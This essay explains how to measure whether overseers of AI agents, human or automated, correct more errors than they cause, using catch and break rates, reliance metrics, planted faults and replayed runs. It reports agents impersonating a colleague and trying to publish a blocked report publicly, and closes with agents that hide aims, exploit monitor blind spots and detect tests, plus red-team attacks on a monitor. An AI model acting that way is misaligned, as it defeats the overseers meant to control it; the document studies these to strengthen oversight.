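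People seem to supervise agents better when they know the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at Claude Code sessions that had run into trouble, such as errors or failed tests. When the user appeared to be a novice at the task, 4% of these sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, compared with 15% when the user appeared to be an expert. The comparison is partly circular, because an AI model judged expertise from the same transcripts, based in part on whether the user tended to correct the agent or the agent tended to correct the user. A session that was going well could therefore make its user look more expert.

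The experiment with silent defects avoids this problem because Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' own ratings of their programming skill. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An organisation choosing people to review an agent's code should therefore probably look first for those who could have written it themselves.

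## Which numbers show that an overseer corrects more than they break?

Suppose Ana and Carl oversee identical systems, each of which makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. Ana and Carl each override 50 decisions. Ana corrects 35 wrong decisions and breaks 15 right ones, while Carl corrects 15 and breaks 35.

| | Ana | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |
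| Override precision | 70% | 30% |
| Catch rate | 35% | 15% |
| Break rate | 1.7% | 3.9% |
| Break-even error rate | 4.5% | 20.6% |
| Accuracy (90% without an overseer) | 92% | 88% |
| Net contribution | +20 | −20 |

A manager who looked only at override rates would think Ana and Carl were doing equally well. The available measures are listed below, roughly from most to least informative.

| Measure | What it can establish | What it leaves out |
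|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented minus harm caused, with all other safeguards in place | Whether the overseer adds safety | Purposes other than safety |
| Rescues minus breaks | Whether the overseer corrects more than they break | How serious each mistake is |
| Catch rate and break rate together | The error rate above which the overseer helps | How often the system is wrong |
| Override precision | Whether a typical override helps | Errors the overseer let through |
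| Catch rate alone | How many errors the overseer corrects | Correct outputs the overseer spoils |
| Override or approval rate | How often the overseer steps in | Whether they were right |
| Time, confidence and trust | Effort and attitude | Whether they were right |

### Override rates, time and confidence

Ana and Carl's identical override rates don't show who is helping, but a high enough rate can show that breaks outnumber rescues. As Schoeffer and colleagues show, if a system is wrong 10% of the time and someone overrides more than 20% of its decisions, most of those overrides must be breaks, because at most 10% of the decisions can be rescued. By the same reasoning, if fewer than 1.5% of the commands are dangerous, the 3% of permission prompts that Anthropic's users reject must include more harmless commands than dangerous ones.

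The time an overseer spends is no better a measure. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment on permission displays, showing people the agent's earlier steps more than doubled their median time, but the break-even error rate stayed the same. Confidence can be just as uninformative. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were almost as sure of their code when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one.

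Surveys of trust are an even less direct measure of whether overseers correct more than they break. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people's stated reliance on an AI explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Even if surveys predicted this perfectly, they wouldn't show whether people follow the right advice.

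Accuracy is a much better measure, but it can rise without any improvement in the overseer's judgement. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, adding explanations raised accuracy by 2.1 points with one display and 3.8 with another. Participants overrode the AI's wrong verdicts about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the researchers found no evidence that explanations helped participants tell right verdicts from wrong ones. The AI was right 75% of the time, so participants could raise their accuracy just by overruling it less.

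### Override precision and catch rate

When there are only two options, every override is either a rescue or a break, so an override precision above 50% means that the overseer makes more rescues than breaks. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the overrides then do more good than harm.

But override precision doesn't show how many errors got through. Someone who corrects one glaring error a year and approves everything else has a precision of 100%. Ana's precision was 70%, but she left 65 of the system's 100 errors uncorrected.

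Catch rate has the opposite weakness, because anyone can get a perfect score by overriding everything. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from a browser game in which players approved or blocked a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Over about 40,000 plays, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. About two in five of the players with a perfect catch rate blocked more than that.

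The game was much easier than real supervision in one respect, because players knew it was a test and about a third of the commands were threats. It still shows why researchers should report a break rate alongside a catch rate, which they don't always do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 studies, of which 13 measured how often people accepted wrong advice but only eight measured how often they rejected correct advice.

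### Could the difference be luck?

An overseer who cannot spot errors can still improve on an AI's results by chance in a small sample. Schoeffer and colleagues consider an AI that gets seven of ten cases right and a person who overrides three of the ten at random. The person has an 18% chance of improving on the AI. If the AI gets 60 of 100 cases right and the person overrides five at random, the chance is 31%.

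McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing two sets of results on the same cases, helps to rule out luck. It asks how surprising the gap between rescues and breaks would be if each override were equally likely to be either. If R is the number of rescues and B the number of breaks, the test score is

**(R − B) / √(R + B)**

Ana's score is (35 − 15)/√50, or about 2.8, and Carl's is −2.8. Researchers usually treat a score above about 2 or below about −2 as evidence of a real difference. If rescues and breaks were equally likely, a gap at least this large would appear about once in 150 samples of 50 overrides. So Ana is probably helping, and Carl is probably doing harm.

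With seven rescues and three breaks, Ana's precision would still be 70%, but her score would be only 1.3, and chance alone would produce a gap that big about a third of the time. The closer an overseer's precision is to 50%, the more overrides we need to distinguish it from chance. An overseer whose overrides are right 55% of the time would typically need about 400 of them to reach a score of 2.

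The score measures how strong the evidence is that an overseer helps, not how much they help. Decisions the overseer left alone don't affect it. Ana would score 2.8 whether her 50 overrides came from 1,000 decisions or a million, although her effect on overall accuracy would be tiny in the second case.

The test also assumes that the overrides are independent and that we know which ones were right. If Carl made 20 of his breaks because he misread one policy, they are closer to one mistake than to 20.

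### Measures of reliance

Researchers who study how people use AI advice often want to know what someone would have decided without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people to answer first, then show them the AI's answer and let them change their mind. They look only at cases where the two initially disagree, and calculate two rates:

- **Relative AI reliance** = cases where the person switches to the AI's correct answer ÷ all cases where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right
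- **Relative self-reliance** = cases where the person keeps their correct answer ÷ all cases where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong

To apply these measures to Ana and Carl, we need their first answers. Suppose each initially disagreed with the system in 150 cases, and was right in 50 and wrong in 100. Ana kept her answer in 35 of the 50 cases where she was right and 15 of the 100 where she was wrong, which gives a relative self-reliance of 70% and a relative AI reliance of 85%. Carl's figures are 30% and 65%.

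We can use these rates to tell people who are bad at the task from people who are bad at using advice. Without advice, Ana and Carl would each be right 85% of the time. Carl does worse than Ana only because he defers to the advice in the wrong cases.

A high relative self-reliance doesn't imply a high catch rate, though. Ana's relative self-reliance is 70%, but she was initially right about only half of the system's errors, so her catch rate is 35%. Someone who was initially right about just two of the 100 errors and kept both answers would have a relative self-reliance of 100% and a catch rate of 2%.

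The two rates also don't show how often each kind of disagreement arises. Schemmer and colleagues tested 200 people on hotel reviews, some of them fake, and chose reviews on which the AI was right half the time, although its normal accuracy was 86%. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. If participants relied on the AI in the same way on ordinary reviews, and their first answers were equally good whether the AI was right or wrong, their final answers would be about 65% accurate, compared with 86% for the AI alone.

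Reporting only one of the rates can make a change look better than it is. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included examples than when they only highlighted features of the case. But relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI, including when it was wrong.

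Asking overseers for a first answer also changes their task. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may stick to their initial guess, and that many real overseers never make an independent decision. For example, someone who approves an agent's commands doesn't write their own first.

### How close is the overseer to the best possible result?

An overseer can do badly by following the machine too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these losses by comparing the person's actual score with three others:

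- The **baseline** is the score of whichever partner does better alone. For Ana and Carl, this is the system's 90%.
- The **benchmark** is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and chooses between them as well as the information allows. If it were always possible to tell who was right, this would be 95%, because both partners are wrong in the other 5% of cases.
- The **matched benchmark** is the best score the ideal decision-maker could get while siding with the machine exactly as often as the overseer did. Ana and Carl each sided with the system in 100 of their 150 disagreements. The system was right in exactly 100, so this score is also 95%.

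The two losses are then

**Reliance loss = (benchmark − matched benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)**

**Discrimination loss = (matched benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)**

Ana and Carl both have a reliance loss of zero, because they follow the system the right number of times. Ana's discrimination loss is (95 − 92)/5, or 60%, so she achieves 40% of the possible improvement. Carl's is (95 − 88)/5, or 140%. A total loss above 100% means the pair does worse than the better partner alone. Telling Carl to trust the system more might reduce the harm, but it wouldn't stop him from choosing the wrong cases to override.

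Guo and colleagues found this problem when they re-analyzed an earlier experiment on law-school admission questions. The original researchers had suggested that explanations didn't help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that over-reliance hurt people's performance only a little, and that accepting the AI's answers to the wrong questions hurt it far more. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers, so no training or display could have made them very useful as overseers.

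The benchmark is hard to estimate because we rarely know how accurate someone could be with the available information. We can get an upper limit by assuming that someone could always tell who was right. But if the best achievable accuracy in Ana's job were only 93%, she would already be getting two-thirds of the possible improvement. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower estimate by grouping similar cases and checking the results on separate data.

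### Forecast value added and marginal contribution

Companies that forecast sales have a simpler measure. Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, defines forecast value added as the change in a forecast's performance that results from one step in the process. If performance means average error, the formula is

**Forecast value added = error before the step − error after it**

In his illustration, assuming that sales will stay the same gives an average error of 50%. Software reduces this to 40%, but managers' adjustments raise it to 42%, undoing 2 of the software's 10 points of improvement.

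The same subtraction works for Ana and Carl. Ana lowers the error rate from 10% to 8%, so she adds 2 percentage points, while Carl takes away 2. For decisions with two options, this difference equals the net contribution divided by the number of decisions.

Measuring each step separately also shows why an overseer's value depends on the other safeguards. Suppose the company installs a filter that corrects 30 of the 35 errors Ana would have caught and creates no new ones. Ana now makes five rescues. If she still makes 15 breaks, her marginal contribution falls from +20 to −10, although she is no worse at her job.

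The order in which safeguards are applied affects how many catches are credited to each. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, the testers alone caught far more dangerous commands than they would have added to the automated reviewer's total. If two safeguards catch exactly the same errors, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both could be disastrous. Before dropping a safeguard that adds little, an organisation should check how reliable the others are.

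### Weighing mistakes by harm

Weighting by harm can reverse either overseer's result. Carl does more good than harm if his average rescue prevents more than 2.3 times as much harm as his average break causes. If one of Ana's 15 breaks did 50 times as much harm as each of the others, her contribution would fall from +20 to −29.

Schoeffer and colleagues suggest adapting the F-score, a measure from machine learning that can weight accepting a wrong output differently from rejecting a correct one. One common version counts the first mistake as four times as bad as the second. Under this version, Carl's decisions score 0.920, slightly above the 0.918 for leaving every output alone. But a fixed ratio treats every missed error as equally serious.

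Grading individual cases is more precise. For its comparison of flagged coding sessions, Anthropic had a model rate harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. These grades rank harms, but adding them up would be a mistake, because a 10 could easily be thousands of times as bad as a 5. An organisation would first need to convert them into units it can add, such as money or hours of repair work.

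The conversion involves guesswork, so it is worth checking whether the overseer still shows a net benefit under other plausible values. Listing the most serious cases separately also helps.

### What an average can hide

If Ana and Carl worked on the same team, their combined record would be 50 rescues and 50 breaks. A manager who looked only at the total would conclude that oversight made no difference, even though the team would do better if Ana handled all the overrides. To be sure that Ana is better and doesn't just get easier cases, the manager would need to assign cases at random or compare the two on similar ones.

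Results can also differ by type of case. Suppose 14 of Carl's overrides relied on information from phone calls that the system lacked, and 12 of these were rescues and two were breaks. His other 36 overrides would then be three rescues and 33 breaks. Letting him override only when he has such information would change his contribution from −20 to +10.

The average miss rate in Wauters's game was about one in three, but it varied by type of command. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands and 35% of those that went beyond the agent's task, such as reading stored passwords. They did worst with a command that looked like a routine script, approving it 64.7% of the time even though the agent's log showed that it sent data to an outside server.

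In the forecasting study by Fildes and colleagues, large adjustments tended to help while small ones often did harm, so the large adjustments are a group worth keeping. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets later combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. That is a small benefit for the time managers spent, although many products did benefit.

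Some companies have acted on such results. Gilliland reports that at Newell Rubbermaid, adjustments made forecasts 2 points worse on average, and analysts plotted the results for individual products to see the variation behind that average. The mattress company Tempur-Pedic stopped making salespeople adjust every forecast and instead challenged them to beat the software, which reduced pointless changes.

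Anyone who divides the data into enough groups will find some that look good by chance. An organisation should therefore choose the groups in advance, or check a promising one on new cases before changing its rules.

### What a net count leaves out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that organisations also use oversight to serve ethical priorities and comply with the law. Some of these benefits would not appear in any count of rescues and breaks.

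Accountability can matter even if a machine would have decided the same way. Schemmer and colleagues note that it matters ethically whether AI advice led someone to abandon a correct answer or the person would have been wrong anyway. The decision is equally wrong in both cases, but in the first the advice caused the mistake.

Human oversight can also give people the right to contest a decision. A person refused a loan may reasonably want their case heard by someone who can change the decision, even if the refusal stands. An organisation can measure this separately, for example by tracking how many people get a review, how long they wait, and whether the reviewer considers new evidence.

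Corrections can also improve later versions of a system. Suppose Ana reports the fault behind one of her rescues, and engineers fix it, which prevents 40 errors the following year. Her net count rises by only one, for the original rescue. It may even fall the next year, because fewer errors are left for her to catch. Organisations should record the errors prevented by such fixes as well as those the overseer corrects.

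Finally, a person may be able to stop a system that has started to fail. In an ordinary year nobody needs to, so this adds nothing to the count. Even Carl would do more good than harm if a faulty update pushed the system's error rate above 21% and his catch and break rates stayed the same. But an organisation can keep that protection without accepting his bad overrides. It could let him halt the system but not change individual decisions, and run drills to measure how quickly he notices a failure and how often he shuts down a system that is working properly.

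## How should an AI agent's overseer be tested?

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a safeguard that can fail and so needs testing. Most of the studies of agent supervision described above left out either the break rate or what would have happened without the person. An organisation that runs its own agent can measure both, because it can plant faults and copy the agent partway through a task.

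### Deciding what to count

An overseer can judge single actions, plans or finished tasks, and someone who is good at one may be bad at another. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs by teams of agents back to the first error. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before it showed was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, though the agents rarely acted on it. An AI model made these judgements, so some may be wrong. But if the pattern holds, an overseer who sees only one action at a time will often miss the original error, so the organisation should also test how well overseers review plans.

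The break rate also depends on whether it is measured per action or per task. If each task includes 17 actions that need approval, an overseer who wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions will interfere with about 16% of harmless tasks.

Before the test starts, the organisation should write down which outcomes count as harm and how much each matters. Gaube and colleagues include the risks that an intervention creates, such as stopping a database update halfway through. If the organisation chose the weights after seeing the results, it could easily favour the overseer it already preferred.

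### Mixing faults with harmless actions

The test needs planted faults and harmless actions in the same queue. Some of the harmless ones should look alarming, such as deleting a folder at the user's request. Otherwise an overseer could score well by blocking anything that contains the word "delete".

The proportion of faults in a test can change the result. Epping, Caplin and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells (*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, 2026). When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51% of those cells. Taking a majority vote made this slightly worse, because the vote usually misses whatever most students miss.

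The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 users of an app for labelling medical images. A third of the images were tests, after which users learned the right answer. The rest were the real work, and 20% of those showed cancerous cells throughout the experiment. When 20% of the test images did too, users missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. When the researchers increased the share among the test images to 50%, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the real work and raised more false alarms.

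Planting faults in an overseer's normal queue can change how they treat real cases, especially if they find out which faults were planted. One solution is to make planted faults a permanent part of the job, as airports do, so that overseers are tested under their normal working conditions. Another is to plant very few faults and delay the feedback, but collecting enough data then takes much longer.

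### From planted faults to real ones

Suppose an overseer sees 100 planted faults and 1,900 harmless actions. They stop 40 of the faults and make matters worse on 19 of the harmless actions, so their catch rate is 40% and their break rate is 1%. In real use, the agent makes 20 faults per 10,000 actions. If the two rates stay the same, the results are as follows.

| | Test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
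| Actions | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Faults | 100 (5%) | 20 (0.2%) |
| Rescues | 40 | 8 |
| Breaks | 19 | about 100 |
| Breaks per rescue | about 0.5 | about 12.5 |

In the test, the overseer made two rescues for every break. At work, the overseer makes 12.5 breaks for every rescue, so oversight does more good than harm only if a missed fault is more than about 12.5 times as harmful as a break. That is easily true if the faults delete customer records and each break wastes a minute, but probably false if most of the faults are untidy file names.

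The figure of 12.5 is also imprecise because the sample is small. The true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 50% and the true break rate from 0.6% to 1.6%, so the required cost ratio could be as low as 6 or as high as 25.

Both rates might also fall when faults become rarer. If only the catch rate halves, the ratio doubles to 25, but if both rates halve, it stays at 12.5. An organisation that can't plant faults at a realistic rate should at least run the test at two different rates to see whether the results rise or fall.

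Review time counts too. At 20 seconds per action, checking 10,000 actions takes about 56 hours, or seven hours for each rescue.

### Comparing reviewers on copies of the same run

The organisation should compare four arrangements: no reviewer, a person, an automated reviewer, and both together. It needs to test the combination directly instead of estimating its effect from the results for each reviewer alone, because people may check less carefully when they know that software is also checking. The agent without a reviewer can work in a sealed copy of the organisation's systems, where it can't do real damage.

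Running each arrangement once would tell us little, because the same agent's results vary so much from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical runs of a coding agent on 32 test cases. In 16 cases, the agent passed on some runs and failed on others. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that the score from a single run can differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run researchers use. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that, with a set of 500 coding tasks, it takes about nine runs to detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

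Copying a run at the moment of intervention removes much of this noise, because both versions share everything that happened earlier. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) did this with agents in the simulated back office of an online shop.

1. They restored the shop to its exact state before a chosen action, and checked that every earlier step gave the same result as before.
2. They carried out the overseer's replacement action and let the same agent continue alone, five times.
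3. They restored the shop again, carried out the agent's original action, and let the agent continue another five times.
4. They subtracted the second success rate from the first.

In one run, an agent failed to send a customer a complete email about compensation for a late delivery. When an overseer corrected the email, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five after the original email, a gain of 80 percentage points. Another overseer instead changed the amount of a refund. None of the five continuations then succeeded, compared with three of five with the original amount, a loss of 60 points.

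The third step is essential because agents often recover without help. When the researchers restarted failed runs from a random step and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without this comparison, an overseer would get credit for those recoveries.

Canale and Soulis also had five AI models watch runs live. Each model could replace one action per run, just before the agent did something irreversible, and didn't know whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol improved the success rate of failing runs by 45 points when it studied them afterwards, knowing they had failed, but by only 31 points when it intervened live. Three other models showed no clear difference, so the gap may be peculiar to GPT-6.1 Sol. Still, an organisation shouldn't assume that the overseer best at diagnosing failures afterwards would also be the best at preventing them.

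Needless interventions did almost no harm on average in this experiment, because the agents usually completed the task anyway. Counting every needless intervention as a break would therefore have made the overseers look worse than they were.

The experiment was easier than real supervision in some ways. The researchers kept only runs that nearly always failed or nearly always succeeded when restarted, and 62 of the 87 runs were heading for failure. The overseers were also AI models, which can see the same run many times without remembering it. A human would remember the run, but testers need the human's decision only once, since copies of the agent can continue from there. If the agent later asks for approval again, the testers should answer by the same rule in both versions.

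Five copies are enough to estimate the average effect of many interventions, but too few to judge a single one. If the agent would succeed half the time with or without the intervention, the measured effect will typically be off by about 30 percentage points with five copies on each side, and by about 10 with 50.

The same method can compare interventions. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) lists alternatives to blocking an action, including narrowing the request, asking the user what they meant and undoing an earlier step. An overseer who blocks too much might do better with one of these.

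### What can't be copied

Copying works only for the parts of the world that the testers control. A live website may change its prices between one copy and the next, or sell the last ticket to somebody else. Testers can save the pages the agent has already seen, but not the ones it would have visited after a different decision.

Other people are even harder to reset. Once an agent has emailed a supplier, nobody can undo the email's effect on the supplier. Testers can have an AI model play the supplier, but the result then depends on how realistic that model is, just as Waymo's replays depended on assumptions about other drivers.

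Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for information. Instead, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. Restoring the agent's memory would have left the account renamed. The researchers judged that restoring only the agent's own state would have fixed 35 of the 95 failures.

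Some actions also become dangerous when testers repeat them. A restored agent may send a payment a second time, so the copies need a fake bank. Few systems offer even basic ways to undo what an agent has done. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found such methods in only 27 of 435 works.

Finally, some harm appears long after a test ends. A leaked password may do no damage for six months, so testers have to score the leak itself and estimate the average harm it would cause. This brings back some of the guesswork that copying was supposed to remove.

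### How much reliability does review buy?

An organisation can't usually afford to check everything, so it also needs to know how much it gains from each review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, studied this with 16 AI agents that answered questions about 750 patient records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed after a scan. Each agent stated how confident it was, and the researchers' rule sent the least confident answers to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

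**share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate**

The researchers chose each agent's confidence threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent passed only if the test results gave 95% confidence that the arrangement was at least 76% reliable.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone, first half | 72.8% | 72.5% |
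| Share of cases reviewed, second half | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate that would still pass | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The two agents were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human work because its confidence was a worse guide to whether it was right. In a comparison of the two halves of the data, each additional correct answer took roughly 3.9 reviews with GPT-5.4 and 2.3 with Sonnet 5.

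These figures depend on the untested assumption that reviewers resolve 90% of the cases they receive. The real rate could easily be lower, because the cases sent to them tend to be harder. If they resolved only 75%, Sonnet 5 would still pass but GPT-5.4 wouldn't. The assumption also means that no arrangement could exceed 90%, however many cases people reviewed. With the researchers' 5-point safety margin, even a target of 85% meant sending more than 90% of cases to people.

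*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in the US food-aid programme, has to make a similar assumption. In one version, people check the cases that an AI flags and also do ordinary reviews of the rest. The results are more sensitive to how often reviewers fail to correct a flagged error than to how often the AI misses one, because unflagged cases can still get an ordinary review, while flagged cases get no second check.

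Both studies could measure the success rate instead of assuming it by giving reviewers cases with known correct answers. Until somebody does this, these results are better for comparing agents than for deciding how many reviewers to hire.

### Auditing approvals

Planted faults show how an overseer handles the faults that testers thought of. To learn how the overseer handles other faults, the organisation should have a second person judge a random sample of real approvals without seeing the first verdict.

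Random audits need to be large. In the example above, 12 faults per 10,000 actions get past the overseer, so an audit of 1,000 approvals would find about one on average and have roughly a 30% chance of finding none. The organisation can get more from the same effort by sampling risky kinds of action more heavily and adjusting for that when it calculates the total. It should also audit some refusals to find out how many breaks occur in real work.

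### Disasters too rare to observe

A clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters. If a disaster has probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the true rate. After 300 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean trials. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) uses this rule to set its number of agent runs.

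The trials have to be independent, so 30 attempts at each of ten tasks don't count as 300 trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) cites developers' published results that don't fit the formula, including one from repeated attempts at a single task and another that counted tasks the model had attempted 30 times each. A developer's "0%" is even less informative when reported without the number of trials.

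Testing the agent and the overseer separately can reduce the number of trials needed. If the agent attempts nothing disastrous in 3,000 representative runs, we can be 95% confident that it attempts a disaster in fewer than one run in 1,000. If the overseer stops all of 30 different planted disasters, we can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in ten. If both bounds hold, fewer than one run in 10,000 should end in disaster. We can be at least 90% confident of this, because each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

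This shortcut works only if real disasters are as easy to recognise as the planted ones and the overseer is as alert during ordinary work as during the test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) similarly warns that safety certificates based on clean tests rely on assumptions the tests don't check. Spreading the 30 planted disasters over several months and many overseers would make the assumption about alertness more plausible, though the result would then describe the team and not any one person.

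### When to test again

Chatrath and colleagues say an organisation has to test again by rerunning the agent if the agent, its tools or the kind of work changes. If only the target or the cost of a review changes, the organisation can recalculate from its existing records.

A better agent leaves the overseer fewer faults to correct. If the fault rate in the example fell from 20 to 5 per 10,000 actions, a missed fault would have to do 50 times as much harm as a break. The remaining faults may also be different. Canale and Soulis tried to collect new test cases from a stronger agent, but in 210 attempts they found only three failures that it tended to repeat, and none was consistent enough to use. Faults collected from last year's agent may therefore be too easy or irrelevant.

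If developers change what the overseer sees, they should also run a new test with people. In experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a redesigned display made users faster and more confident but did not help them catch more wrong answers.

### Checks that people switch off

An overseer can do well in a test but prevent little harm in real use because users avoid the checks. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users had let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox, which allows Codex to do almost anything. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule exempting some commands from approval, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

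The organisation should therefore count harm in every session where it introduced the checks, including those where the user switched them off. If an overseer catches 40% of faults in the sessions it checks, but users switch the checks off in a quarter of sessions, it catches only 30% of faults overall, assuming faults are equally common in both kinds of session. Faults may be more common in the unchecked sessions if people in a hurry are also more careless.

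Testers should also keep watching the agent after the overseer blocks an action, because an obstacle can lead an agent to try something worse. At Anthropic, an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public site instead, and auto mode stopped it. A test that ended at the first block would count as a success even if the agent then found another way to do the damage.

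### Agents that hide their aims

All of these methods assume that the agent makes honest mistakes. An honest agent's mistakes don't depend on who is watching, so the overseer's average catch rate is a reasonable guide to how many go uncaught. But an agent that wanted to cause harm and hide it could choose the kinds of action its overseer tends to miss.

Suppose an overseer catches 99% of nine kinds of harmful action and none of a tenth. If all ten are equally common, the catch rate is 89%. If an agent discovers the weakness and uses only the tenth kind, the catch rate is zero. The 3/n rule fails for the same reason, because an agent can behave perfectly in every trial while it waits for the right moment to cause harm.

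Such an agent might also recognise the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that if a model adopts a particular strategy whenever it infers it is being tested, this limits how much all the tests together can reveal.

A better test is to have people, or another AI model, use knowledge of how the overseer works to try to get harmful actions past it. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to do this with auto mode. Apollo shared some of its successful attacks so that Anthropic could fix the weaknesses, and kept others secret for a second test. After the fixes, auto mode caught about half of the secret attacks that it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

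Keeping some attacks secret showed that the fixes worked on more than the examples Anthropic had seen. But the 7% applies only to those attacks, and a capable agent might invent others. The organisation should therefore report the overseer's worst results as well as the average, and list where the overseer can't see the agent's actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Codex could do harm inside its sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't monitor, so Auto-review would catch none of that harm, however well it judges the requests it receives.
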